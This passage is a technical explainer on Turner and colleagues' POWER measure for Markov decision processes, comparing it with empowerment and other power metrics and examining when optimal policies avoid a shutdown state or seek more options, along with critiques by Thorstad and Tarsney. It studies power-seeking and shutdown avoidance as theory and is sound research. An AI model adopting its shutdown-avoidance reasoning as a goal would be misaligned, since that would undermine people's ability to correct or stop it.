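If the door leads to a terminal state instead, the POWER of the maze cells approaches 32/33, while that of the terminal state stays at 1/2. This gap of 0.47 is more than three times the gap between a dead end and a three-way junction for a short-sighted agent. Environments where the agent can be permanently shut down have this structure, and they are the main subject of Turner and colleagues' theorems.

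## Would a simpler measure draw the same map?

Estimating POWER means solving the MDP for thousands of reward functions, so a measure that is faster to compute and ranks states in the same order would often be enough. For a very short-sighted agent on a grid, counting the cells it could be in after its next step gives the same ranking.

The far-sighted maps are brightest near the middle of a maze, so a measure of centrality might draw a similar map. One candidate is closeness centrality, which *Centralities in complex networks* (2021) defines through the total distance from one node of a network to all the others. A node with a smaller total is more central. Degree centrality, the number of neighbours a node has, would not work because it is the same for Harris's two junctions.

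### POWER and average distance

Take a grid of n cells where the agent can stay in any cell, and let M be the highest reward in the grid. If γ is close enough to 1, the agent walks to the cell with reward M and stays there. When that cell is d steps away, the agent first spends d−1 steps in other cells. Each of these steps has a weight of about 1−γ and pays less than M. If we call the difference the shortfall,

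**POWER(s, γ) ≈ E[M] − (1−γ) · E[total shortfall on the way].**

The error is of order (1−γ)². The average of M is n/(n+1) wherever the agent starts, so differences between cells come from the shortfall.

With IID rewards, every cell is equally likely to be the best. An agent in the centre of the 3×3 grid needs no intermediate steps to reach the best cell if it is the centre or the middle of a side, and one if it is a corner, so the average number of intermediate steps is 4/9.

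| Starting cell | Average distance | Average intermediate steps | Expected total shortfall | Approximate POWER at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4/3 | 4/9 | 0.133 | 0.899 |
| Middle of a side | 5/3 | 7/9 | 0.258 | 0.897 |
| Corner | 2 | 10/9 | 0.377 | 0.896 |

The average number of intermediate steps is always the average distance minus (n−1)/n, which is 8/9 here, so their maps have the same pattern. The POWER map resembles both.

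How close the resemblance is depends on the routes. Once M is fixed, the other rewards are spread evenly between 0 and M, so an intermediate cell that the agent can't avoid costs M/2 on average. In a maze without loops, there is only one route to each cell, and the formula becomes

POWER(s, γ) ≈ n/(n+1) · [1 − (1−γ)/2 · (average distance − (n−1)/n)].

For an end cell of the three-cell corridor, this gives 3/4 − (1−γ)/8, or 0.74875 at γ = 0.99, which agrees with the exact value to five decimal places. In such a maze, POWER and closeness centrality rank the cells in the same order, apart from ties, when γ is close enough to 1.

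Loops let the agent choose the better of several routes. There are two routes from the centre of the 3×3 grid to a corner, which lowers the expected shortfall from M/2 to M/3. Average distance doesn't reflect this. Suppose a 2×2 block has an extra cell attached at each of two opposite corners. All four block cells have the same average distance, 4/3. But the longest walk from the two cells with an attachment includes a choice of routes, so their expected shortfall is 1/6, compared with 4/21 for the other two, and they have slightly more POWER. The difference is only about 0.0002 at γ = 0.99, so average distance would serve just as well for most purposes.

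Discounted reachability covers both kinds of agent with one formula. It adds up γᵈ over all the states the agent can reach, where d is the distance to each. When γ is near 0, only the neighbours add a noticeable amount. When γ is near 1, γᵈ is roughly 1 − (1−γ)d, so the sum ranks cells by their total distance to the others. On an ordinary grid, discounted reachability therefore reproduces both of Harris's patterns. It also takes little compute, since a program needs only one shortest-path search per cell.

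### Empowerment on the same grid

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. It is the mutual information, in bits, between a sequence of n actions and the agent's observation afterwards, maximized over all ways of choosing the actions. Mutual information is the average amount that one variable reveals about another. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that, in a deterministic world, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps.

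| Steps (n) | Centre | Middle of a side | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 3 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 8 cells, 3.00 bits |
| 4 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

At n = 1, empowerment ranks the cells in the same order as POWER does for a short-sighted agent, since both depend only on the number of possible next cells. At n = 2, its ranking also matches the ranking by average distance. From n = 4 on, the empowerment map is flat. POWER flattens too as γ approaches 1, but the centre still scores slightly higher at γ = 0.99 because the agent has to pass through the cells on its way. Empowerment, by contrast, counts a cell one step away the same as one n steps away.

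Salge and colleagues call this flattening the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" in their survey. An agent that can reach everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. With 100 steps in a 10×10 maze, every cell scores log(100). Klyubin's original map of such a maze used five steps, and its values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or about 11 to 46 reachable cells.

Klyubin's team also found that cells with higher five-step empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze. This is surprising, because five steps don't reach most of the maze. Anthony and colleagues later found a similar correlation with closeness centrality, both in a grid with a pushable box and in random networks. The correlation did not hold when the agent could not reach the box within n steps. According to the survey, nobody knew in general when local empowerment would track such global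 properties. For POWER on a grid with stay moves, the far-sighted approximation gives a reason. The agent may need to go to any cell, and a longer trip lowers its return.

### States that the agent can reach but not keep

So far the agent could stay in any cell and retrace its steps. When it can't, the simpler measures can be badly wrong. In an appendix to the 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues argue that discounted reachability and closeness centrality account for distance but not for control over the future.

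Suppose the agent can step from start to X or Y. If both are terminal states, POWER at start is 2/3 for every γ. If X instead leads only to Y, the agent can spend only one step in X, and POWER at start is 2/3 − γ/6, which falls to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Average distance and discounted reachability from start are the same in both MDPs, because X and Y are always one step away. Empowerment distinguishes the two MDPs when n is 2 or more. It is 1 bit when both states are terminal and 0 bits when the agent must end in Y.

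The error is larger when movement is forced. An agent that has to walk through ten new states in a fixed order reaches more states than one that chooses between two terminal states. For γ near 1, discounted reachability therefore ranks the forced walk above the choice, whereas POWER ranks it below, at 1/2 compared with 2/3. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection to reachability that a state may remain accessible only because other agents or outside forces bring it about.

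### Choices that the agent can or can't make independently

The main difficulty with empowerment is that it can miss differences in the choices available over time. In each of two example MDPs, the agent first goes to B₁ or B₂ and then to a terminal state, T₁ or T₂. In the first MDP, the agent can reach either terminal state from either B₁ or B₂. In the second, B₁ leads only to T₁ and B₂ only to T₂. After any number of steps, the agent could be in either of two states, so empowerment is 1 bit in both MDPs for every horizon n. Summing empowerment over all horizons, with or without discounting, therefore doesn't distinguish them either.

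POWER distinguishes independent choices from linked ones. If the choices are independent, the agent takes the better state each time, and POWER is 2/3. If they are linked, a good first state may come with a bad terminal one. At γ = 0.5, each path is then worth the average of its two rewards, and POWER is 37/60, or about 0.617. The difference disappears at both ends of the range of γ, where only one of the two choices matters.

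Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon, and that letting the horizon grow doesn't always remove the arbitrariness. Suppose an agent must alternate between a hub and either of two outer states. From the hub, it can reach two states in an odd number of steps but only one in an even number, so empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits as the horizon grows, never settling. POWER at the hub settles at 7/12.

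They concede that one could adjust empowerment to handle these cases, perhaps by measuring the information between actions and the whole trajectory of states instead of just the last state. They still prefer POWER for MDPs because it is built from optimal value. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a trajectory version. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so the independent choices correctly score 2 bits and the tied ones 1 bit.

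Counting trajectories, however, changes the map of the 3×3 grid. Over two steps there are 21 trajectories from the centre, 15 from the middle of a side and 11 from a corner. As the horizon grows, the ratio of the centre's count to a corner's approaches two, a lead of one bit, so this map never flattens. But most of these trajectories involve pacing back and forth, which is not the uniquely best plan for any reward function. POWER averages only optimal payoffs, so such trajectories add nothing to it.

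Empowerment researchers have also revised the measure. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) propose a version with feedback, in which the agent can adjust later actions to what it observes. They report that this version is more robust in noisy environments. Turner's counterexamples are deterministic, so that result does not address them.

### Newer measures of power

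Other researchers have put goals back into the measure without using reward functions. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set out to measure the power of a person whom an AI system is helping. A goal in their framework is a set of states that the person might want to bring about. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, simplify the formula. A person's capability C for a goal is the discounted probability of reaching it, and individual power is

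I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all goals g. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be above 1, and they suggest 2.

If every cell of a deterministic grid is one goal and the person walks straight to it, C is γᵈ. Individual power is then the logarithm of discounted reachability, with γ^ζ in place of γ. For γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the 3×3 grid scores 2.78 bits in the centre, 2.69 in the middle of a side and 2.60 in a corner. This ranking matches POWER's. But like reachability, the formula counts a goal as attained once the person gets there, so it gives start the same score whether or not the person can remain at X. The 2025 formula can avoid this problem with goals such as "be at X after ten steps". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generalise this by letting a goal be any property of a trajectory.

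The exponent ζ rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. At ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, is worth 0 bits, the same as having no choice. POWER is also lower for the coin tosses, at 0.617 against 0.667, but still well above its minimum of 1/2.

More importantly, C, unlike POWER, depends on a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes. Suppose someone has k options, each serving a different goal, and picks the right one less reliably as k grows. Heitzig and Potham calculate that power is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how rational the person is. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19, and further options reduce the person's power. Adding an option can never reduce POWER, because the agent always chooses perfectly.

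The 2025 paper describes a test of its measure in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and part of the grid. The robot's only objective was to increase the person's power, with every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Yang and colleagues also use gridworlds, but they measure "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the policies the agents actually follow. The formula takes no maximum, so an agent that always follows the same fixed sequence of actions scores zero, however many options it has. Effective empowerment therefore partly measures behaviour, whereas POWER and ordinary empowerment describe what an agent could do.

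| Measure | Formula | What counts as a goal | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | (1−γ)/γ · E[V* − R] | Any reward function | Optimal for each goal |
| Empowerment | Maximum of I(actions; state after n steps) | None | Whatever conveys most information |
| Effective empowerment (Yang and colleagues) | I(actions; state after n steps) | None | The policies in use |
| Individual power (Heitzig and Potham) | log₂ Σ C^ζ | Reaching a set of states | A model of the person |

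(I stands for mutual information in the two middle rows.)

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with individual power in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states and a single step. They converted individual power into a score that never falls as individual power rises. The average rank correlation was 0.58 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones). They expect this setting to favour agreement, since every outcome could be somebody's goal.

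When some outcomes matter to nobody, the measures can disagree completely. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals, and an assistant decides which controls work. It can enable either the actions that lead to the goals or a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. Over three steps, the trajectory version of empowerment is 3.7 bits with the goal actions and 9 bits with the switches. An assistant maximising it would therefore enable the switches, leaving the person unable to attain any goal.

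POWER with IID rewards would make the same choice. The switches have 128 settings, and each gets its own random reward, so POWER approaches 128/129 for a far-sighted agent. With the goal actions, the person can end up in only five states, counting the starting one, and POWER approaches 5/6. If the reward functions ignore the switches, the order reverses, because POWER is then 1/2 with the switch board and still approaches 5/6 with the goal actions.

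## Do optimal policies move towards states with more POWER?

A state's POWER is an average over every goal the agent might have, but an optimal agent pursues only one, and a state with little POWER may suit that goal perfectly. Heat maps therefore don't show where agents will go. Finding that out requires solving the MDP for many reward functions and counting how often each action is optimal. The action that leads to more POWER is often optimal for more of these reward functions, but there are exceptions even in MDPs with half a dozen states.

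### POWER-seeking actions

Turner and colleagues compare actions by the POWER of the states they lead to. At a state s, action a seeks more POWER than action a′ if

**E[POWER(s_a, γ)] ≥ E[POWER(s_a′, γ)],**

where s_a and s_a′ are the next states after the two actions. E averages over the possible next states if the outcome is uncertain. In the waiting game, waiting seeks more POWER than taking the candy at every discount rate, because POWER is 2/3 at wait and 1/2 at candy.

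The definition ranks the actions available at one state and one discount rate, so it doesn't classify whole policies as POWER-seeking or not. A policy can take the most POWER-seeking action at one state and the least POWER-seeking action at the next, just as a consumer earns money to spend it.

With IID uniform rewards, moving to s′ and then behaving optimally yields (1−γ)/2 + γ · POWER(s′, γ) on average, which is the quantity in the lower bound on POWER. The most POWER-seeking action is therefore the best first move for an agent that must make that move before it learns its goal. An optimal agent already knows its goal, so it may have good reason to move elsewhere.

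### Counting how often an action is optimal

The optimality probability of an action a at state s is the probability that a randomly drawn reward function has an optimal policy that takes a at s. It describes an agent that knows its reward function. POWER depends on how much reward the agent can obtain on average, whereas optimality probability depends only on which actions are optimal for each reward function, not on how much better they are than the alternatives.

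The waiting game shows how to calculate it. Waiting has the payoff Y = (1−γ)W + γ · max(A, B), and candy has the payoff C. If Y has the value y, waiting is optimal when C is below y, which happens with probability y because C is uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging over Y gives

P(waiting is optimal) = E[Y] = (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = **(3+γ)/6.**

Candy is optimal with the remaining probability, (3−γ)/6. Plotted against γ, both probabilities are straight lines starting at 1/2. The line for waiting rises to 2/3, and the one for candy falls to 1/3. The rise of 1/6 is the net effect of the policy shifts counted earlier (1/4 towards waiting and 1/12 away from it).

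A plot of POWER at wait and at candy would show two horizontal lines, at 2/3 and 1/2. Taking the candy gives up the same amount of POWER at every γ, but a short-sighted agent takes it for half of all reward functions and a far-sighted one for only a third.

In this game, the probability that waiting is optimal equals the average payoff of waiting. The same is true whenever rewards are uniform and the agent chooses between one terminal state and a branch from which it can't reach that state. The branch is optimal with probability (1−γ)/2 + γ · POWER(s′, γ), where s′ is the first state of the branch. This probability is at least 1/2 and, for a given γ, rises with the POWER of s′. If the branches overlap or the rewards have another distribution, a branch with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal.

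To estimate optimality probability from the samples drawn for POWER, a program only has to record which action leads to the highest optimal value for each reward function. This estimate is noisier than the POWER estimate because each reward function contributes a 0 or a 1. With 10,000 reward functions, the standard error can be as large as 0.005.

### Do agents climb the heat map?

The heat maps for short-sighted agents are brightest at junctions, but very short-sighted agents don't head for junctions. Turner proves that if actions are deterministic, all the actions at a state are equally likely to be optimal in the limit as γ approaches 0, counting actions that lead to the same next state as one. The agent moves to the next state with the highest reward, and under IID rewards each next state is equally likely to have it.

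Suppose an agent with γ near 0 stands in a corridor of the maze, next to a three-way junction. It can stay, step to the junction, or step the other way, and each action is optimal for about a third of reward functions. The junction has a POWER of 0.80 and the corridor cell 0.75, but the difference comes from what the agent could do after its next move, and this agent gives later steps almost no weight.

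Far-sighted agents don't gather in the cells with the most POWER either. On the 3×3 grid with γ close to 1, the agent walks to the cell with the highest reward and stays there, and each of the nine cells is equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent that starts in the centre, where POWER is highest, therefore leaves it for eight out of nine reward functions. An agent that starts in a corner leaves just as often, and its first step takes it to a cell with more POWER because both neighbours of a corner have more. Agents pass through central cells more often than through others, but they are no more likely to settle there.

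Staying put can even be both the most POWER-seeking action and the one least often optimal. Turner and colleagues prove that no action can increase the agent's expected POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1. In this limit, a state's POWER reflects every long-run option the agent can reach from it, and moving can only preserve or reduce those options. So if the agent can stay where it is, staying seeks at least as much POWER as any other action.

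The fork in the earlier roommate example illustrates this. Staying at the fork keeps POWER at 6/7, while entering the branch with three terminal states reduces it to 3/4 and entering the branch with two reduces it to 2/3. But the agent has six places where it could settle, counting the fork, and each has the highest reward for a sixth of reward functions. So staying is optimal for only 1/6 of reward functions, compared with 1/2 for the three-way branch and 1/3 for the two-way branch.

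### Avoiding one terminal state

The tendency to preserve POWER is much stronger when one of the options is permanent shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent can stay in any of eleven states, one of which is terminal. With the textbook's reward function, the optimal policy avoids the terminal state. Some other reward function makes the terminal state the best destination, so one could object that this example proves little.

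We can answer the sceptic by counting reward functions. When γ is close enough to 1, the agent settles in the state with the highest reward. Under any continuous IID distribution, each of the eleven states is equally likely to be that state, so optimal policies avoid the terminal state for 10/11 of reward functions. This share gets closer to 1 as the number of states where the agent can settle increases. The terminal state also has less POWER, at 1/2, than the other states, which are all close to 11/12.

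The paper extends the result to an agent that will end up in the terminal state unless it takes preventive action. Prevention is again optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated it is. This holds only in the limit as γ approaches 1, and complicated prevention usually takes longer. Suppose the agent must spend d forced steps on prevention and can then choose among ten other terminal states. With uniform rewards, the formula for a choice between a terminal state and a separate branch gives

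P(prevention is optimal) = 1/2 + (9/22) · γᵈ.

| Steps needed for prevention | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.643 | 0.870 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.870 | 0.909 |

If prevention takes 100 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 is about as likely to accept shutdown as to prevent it. The fraction 10/11 applies to agents whose effective horizon is much longer than the time prevention takes.

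Tic-tac-toe gives a similar result without any state that represents shutdown. Suppose the agent plays noughts and has the centre square, the opponent has crosses in the top-left and top-middle squares, and it is the agent's turn. The opponent is part of the environment, and it completes a row, column or diagonal if it can and otherwise blocks the agent. When the game ends, the agent stays on the final board forever. Each board has its own random reward, so most of the agent's possible goals have nothing to do with winning.

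The agent has six moves. Five let the opponent complete the top row immediately, and each leads to a different final board. The sixth blocks the row and can lead to five other final boards. For γ close to 1, each of the ten boards is best for 10 per cent of reward functions, so blocking is optimal for 50 per cent of them and each of the other moves for 10 per cent.

After the block, the opponent blocks in turn and threatens to complete the left-hand column. Three of the agent's four moves now lose immediately, and the fourth prolongs the game and leads to a choice between two drawn boards. Prolonging the game is optimal for 40 per cent of the reward functions and each losing move for 20 per cent. Prolonging is therefore twice as likely to be optimal as any other move, but one of the losing moves is optimal for most reward functions. Turner uses an action that is optimal with probability 2/5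 to make the same distinction between being optimal more often than each alternative and being optimal for most goals.

### A detour with more POWER

In all of these shutdown and game examples, the options that one action preserves can't be reached after taking the others. If two actions lead to some of the same options, the action with more POWER can be optimal less often. The final version of the paper by Turner and colleagues gives an example in an appendix.

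From its starting state, the agent can go up or diagonally. Going diagonally leads to a state from which it can settle in either of two places. Going up leads to a state from which it can settle in a third place or move across to the diagonal state. As γ approaches 1, the upper state therefore has a POWER of 3/4 and the diagonal state a POWER of 2/3. The agent seeks more POWER by going up.

Each of the three places is best for a third of reward functions. The agent goes up when the best place is the one that only the upper state offers, so going up is optimal for just 1/3 of reward functions. If one of the other two places is best, the agent goes diagonally, because going through the upper state would be a detour. The upper state's POWER includes its access to those two places, but that access doesn't make going up optimal for any more reward functions.

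Adding one action turns the waiting game into an example of the same kind. Suppose the agent can leave candy for wait as well as stay there. Candy then has the same options as start, so its POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3 + γ²/12. POWER at wait remains 2/3, so taking the candy now seeks more POWER than waiting for every γ above 0.

Adding this one action reverses the order of the two states' POWER, but apart from ties it doesn't change what the agent does at start for any reward function. The new route, to candy and then to wait, has a payoff of (1−γ)C + γY. This is a weighted average of the payoffs for staying at candy and for going straight to wait, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Going straight to wait is still optimal with probability (3+γ)/6.

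### A counterexample with a miscalculated probability

An older counterexample has no overlap between the branches and depends on the distribution of rewards instead. It appears in the 2020 version of the paper and in Turner's dissertation. From start, the agent can go up to a terminal state, or go right and pass through two states with only one available action before choosing between two other terminal states. Going right seeks more POWER because it leads to a choice.

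Rewards are IID, but the probability that a reward lies below x is x² instead of x, so high rewards are more common than low ones and the average is 2/3. POWER is 2/3 in the upper terminal state and 2/3 + 2γ/15 in the first state on the right. According to the dissertation, going up is optimal with probability about 0.91 at γ = 0.12. That would be a dramatic counterexample, because going up leads to less POWER.

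The figure can't be correct. At γ = 0.12, the first state on the right has 88 per cent of the weight in that route's return. The agent is mostly comparing one random reward with another from the same distribution, so the probability should be close to 1/2.

To calculate it exactly, let T be the reward of the upper terminal state, F and G the rewards of the two forced states, and M the higher reward of the two terminal states on the right. The payoff for going right is

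Z = (1−γ)F + γ(1−γ)G + γ²M,

and going up is optimal when T ≥ Z. The rest takes four steps:

1. If Z has the value z, then T is at least z with probability 1 − z². The probability that going up is optimal is therefore 1 − E[Z²].
2. A single reward has an average of 2/3 and an average square of 1/2. M is below x only if both of its rewards are, which has probability x⁴, so M has an average of 4/5 and an average square of 2/3.
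3. In the expansion of E[Z²], the squared terms add up to (1−γ)²(1+γ²)/2 + 2γ⁴/3. The cross terms add up to 8γ(1−γ)²/9 + 16γ²(1−γ)(1+γ)/15.
4. Collecting powers of γ and subtracting from 1 gives the result:

**P(going up is optimal) = 1/2 + γ/9 − 13γ²/45 + γ³/9 − γ⁴/10**

| γ | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(going up is optimal) | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.333 |

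At γ = 0.12, going up is optimal with probability 0.509, so the counterexample is valid, but by a small margin. Going up is optimal more often than going right for γ between 0 and about 0.43, though its probability never exceeds 0.512. Above 0.43, going right is optimal more often, and as γ approaches 1 it is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

Changing the discount rate or lengthening the delay on the right couldn't bring the probability near 0.91 with this distribution. Z always averages at least 2/3, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so E[Z²] is at least 4/9. The probability that going up is optimal is therefore at most 5/9, or about 0.556.

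Going up has a small advantage because of the shape of the reward distribution. Most rewards are fairly high and a few are very low, so a single reward is above its average more than half the time. Going right yields a weighted average of several rewards, which reduces the effect of both very low and very high ones. At small γ, going up is therefore slightly more likely to be optimal, even though going right yields more on average. With uniform rewards the effect disappears, and going up is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ²/6, which is never above one half.

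A simulation can confirm the correction. Sampling a hundred reward functions gives a standard error of 0.05, which easily separates 0.51 from 0.91. Showing that the counterexample still holds requires distinguishing 0.509 from 0.5, which takes about 26,000 samples at three standard errors.

The 2022 dissertation still has the wrong figure. In the final version of their paper, Turner and colleagues use the detour as the counterexample instead. Its probability of 1/3 is correct, and it makes the point far more clearly because it works with uniform rewards and the gap is large.

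### When more POWER does mean optimal more often

Turner and colleagues prove two sets of conditions under which the action that seeks more POWER is optimal at least as often as the alternative. One set applies at every discount rate, and the other in the limit as γ approaches 1. Both are easiest to state for IID rewards, but the final version of the paper extends them to other distributions.

At every discount rate, one branch has at least as much POWER as another and is optimal at least as often if it contains a copy of the other, the two branches share no states, and the agent has no other way into them. Containing a copy means that each state in the smaller branch can be matched with a state in the larger one so that every course of action worth taking in the smaller branch has a counterpart with the same timing in the larger one. If the larger branch also contains an option that is uniquely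 best for some reward function and has no counterpart in the smaller branch, it has strictly more POWER and is optimal strictly more often for every γ between 0 and 1.

The proof for optimality probability pairs up reward functions. If the smaller branch is optimal under one reward function, swapping the rewards of its states with those of their counterparts in the larger branch makes the larger branch optimal. This is because the larger branch now offers the payoff that made the smaller one best, and no other action has gained enough to beat it. Under IID rewards, the original and swapped reward functions are equally likely, so every reward function that favours the smaller branch has an equally likely partner that favours the larger one. Any extra options in the larger branch can only increase its probability of being optimal.

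For example, suppose the agent can go to X and choose between two terminal states, or go to Y and choose among three. Y has more POWER, at 3/4 compared with 2/3. The probability that going to Y is optimal is above 1/2 at every γ between 0 and 1, but only barely when γ is near 0, and it rises to 3/5 as γ approaches 1. A much smaller difference between the branches creates the same tendency in the paper's main case study, where a single self-loop lets the agent stay in a state in one branch but not in the corresponding state in the other.

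The theorem strictly requires equal timing. The original waiting game doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent reaches candy in one step but needs two to reach the chocolate or the hug. So the result that waiting is optimal at least half the time at every γ comes from the calculation with uniform rewards, not from this theorem. The counterexample with x² doesn't meet the requirement either, since its terminal states on the right come two steps later than the one above.

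In the limit as γ approaches 1, timing no longer matters, so only long-run options need comparing. If the long-run options that one action leads to include a copy of those that a second action leads to, and the two sets share no states with each other or with any remaining options, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. If the first action also leads to additional options that are each best for some reward function, it is optimal strictly more often, and this remains true for every γ close enough to 1. A similar theorem covers POWER, but it compares everything the agent can reach from each next state and allows the two sets to overlap. This is why the detour has more POWER but a lower optimality probability.

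How close the discount rate must be to 1 depends on the MDP. In the x² example, going right leads to two terminal states and going up leads to one, so the theorem guarantees that going right is optimal more often if the agent is far-sighted enough. The calculated threshold is a discount rate of about 0.43.

Long-run options must also be of the same kind, because counting options of different kinds can mislead. Suppose a far-sighted agent chooses among two terminal states and a cycle that alternates between two states. With uniform rewards, the cycle is best for 7/24 (29 per cent) of reward functions and each terminal state for 35 per cent, because the average of two rewards varies less than a single reward. Turner conjectures, but does not prove, that under uniform rewards a longer cycle is always less likely to be best than a shorter one.

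Neither set of conditions is enough to determine how an agent moves between the cells of an open gridworld. The agent can reach the same cells after any first step, so the branches overlap almost completely, and all the cells have equal POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner also proves that which action is optimal most often can depend on the distribution of rewards, even when they are IID, so no test based only on an MDP's diagram can always identify that action. The dissertation leaves open how often, across randomly generated MDPs, the more POWER-seeking action is also the one more likely to be optimal.

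## How much do the results depend on modelling choices?

Most of the figures so far rest on three assumptions: each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the modeller has already settled what counts as a state, and the agent plans perfectly. Changing any one of these assumptions can alter which of two states has more POWER.

### A distribution that favours shutdown

The definition of POWER works with any bounded distribution of rewards, including one that consists of a single goal. Suppose we are certain that candy has a reward of 1 in the waiting game and everything else has 0. The agent collects 1 on every step at candy, so POWER there is 1, the highest possible value. POWER at wait is 0 because the agent can no longer get to candy. With IID uniform rewards, wait had the higher POWER, at 2/3 compared with 1/2 for candy.

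Turner and colleagues point out that the same trick works for a shutdown state. A distribution that rewards only that state gives it maximal POWER, which seems to contradict the claim that a deactivated agent has little power. In the 2021 version of their paper, they respond by considering a whole family of distributions instead of one. A relabeling changes only which states get which rewards. The orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions that relabeling can produce from it.

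The candy-only distribution has five relabelings, one for each state in the game.

| Only rewarded state | POWER at wait | POWER at candy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Candy | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Chocolate | 1 | 0 |
| Hug | 1 | 0 |

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. Wait wins by two to one, with two abstentions. In their terminology, a state s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions if s never loses such a vote, whichever bounded distribution one starts from:

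**number of relabelings with POWER(s) > POWER(s′) ≥ number with POWER(s) < POWER(s′).**

Between wait and candy, at least half of the votes that aren't ties go to wait, because the swapping argument used earlier for optimality probability also works here. If a distribution gives candy more POWER than wait, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate produces one that gives wait more POWER than candy.

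Relabeling the states doesn't change an IID reward distribution, so its orbit has only one member, and a claim about "most distributions" in the orbit becomes an ordinary inequality. At the other extreme, a single reward function that gives the five states five different rewards has an orbit of 120.

"Most" is a weak claim here because it guarantees only half of the relabelings. It also applies only to pairs of states. Even if shutdown ranks below a second state under most relabelings, and the second ranks below a third under most relabelings, both rankings may not hold together under most of them, because the two majorities may be different relabelings.

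### What equal counting leaves out

The vote counts every relabeling once, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some relabelings than others. Weighting them by likelihood can make a large difference. Suppose a designer wants the agent to go for the candy, and we think the attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success. The agent cares only about candy with probability 0.9, only about chocolate with probability 0.05, and only about a hug with probability 0.05. POWER is then 0.9 at candy and 0.1 at wait.

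This distribution has 30 relabelings. Wait has more POWER in 18 of them, candy has more in 8, and the two tie in 4. So the theorem holds, but it doesn't show that wait probably has more POWER for this agent, because the other 29 relabelings describe beliefs about the designer that we don't have.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. People want to know how AI systems will behave given the choices that designers will actually make, but the theorems assume almost nothing about those choices. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply only that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Thorstad wants an argument for that. The claim may well be true, but it is about engineering, and counting relabelings provides no evidence for it.

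Equal counting can also be used more modestly, to describe ignorance. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney imagines knowing nothing about an agent's final goals. We would then have no reason to expect one outcome to have a higher utility than another, so we should treat every assignment of utilities as exactly as likely as each of its permutations. The results are then a starting point that we should revise if we know anything about the designer or the training, and the candy example shows that the revision can be drastic.

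### Splitting one state into nine

The choice of states matters as much as the choice of rewards, and with IID rewards the first affects the second, because each added state gets its own random reward. An agent that can go to either of two terminal states has a POWER of 2/3. Suppose the second state contains a dial with nine settings, and a modeller decides to count each setting as a separate state. If the agent chooses the setting as it enters, it now has ten terminal states to choose from, and POWER rises to 10/11 even though its surroundings haven't changed.

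The effect depends on two further details, namely whether the nine copies have separate rewards and whether the agent controls which one it gets.

| Second terminal state | POWER | Chance that the first terminal state is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1/2 |
| Nine copies with one shared reward | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1/2 |
| Nine copies with separate rewards, agent chooses | 10/11 = 0.909 | 1/10 |
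| Nine copies with separate rewards, chance decides | 17/27 = 0.630 | 1/2 |

In the last row the agent expects the average of nine rewards, which is seldom far from 1/2. An option that is nearly always mediocre is less useful than one that might be excellent, so POWER falls slightly. (The figure comes from the formula used for the waiting game, (1 + E[Y²])/2, with Y as the average of the nine rewards.)

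*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later paper by Thorstad, bases an objection on state splitting. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can step from any state to any other but can never leave. The states could represent harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that optimal policies will tend to enter it.

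In the textbook grid from the previous section, a far-sighted agent avoided the one terminal state for 10/11 of reward functions. Replacing that state with a Dreamland of 100 states reverses the result. The agent then has 110 places to settle, 100 of them in Dreamland, so it enters Dreamland for 10/11 of reward functions.

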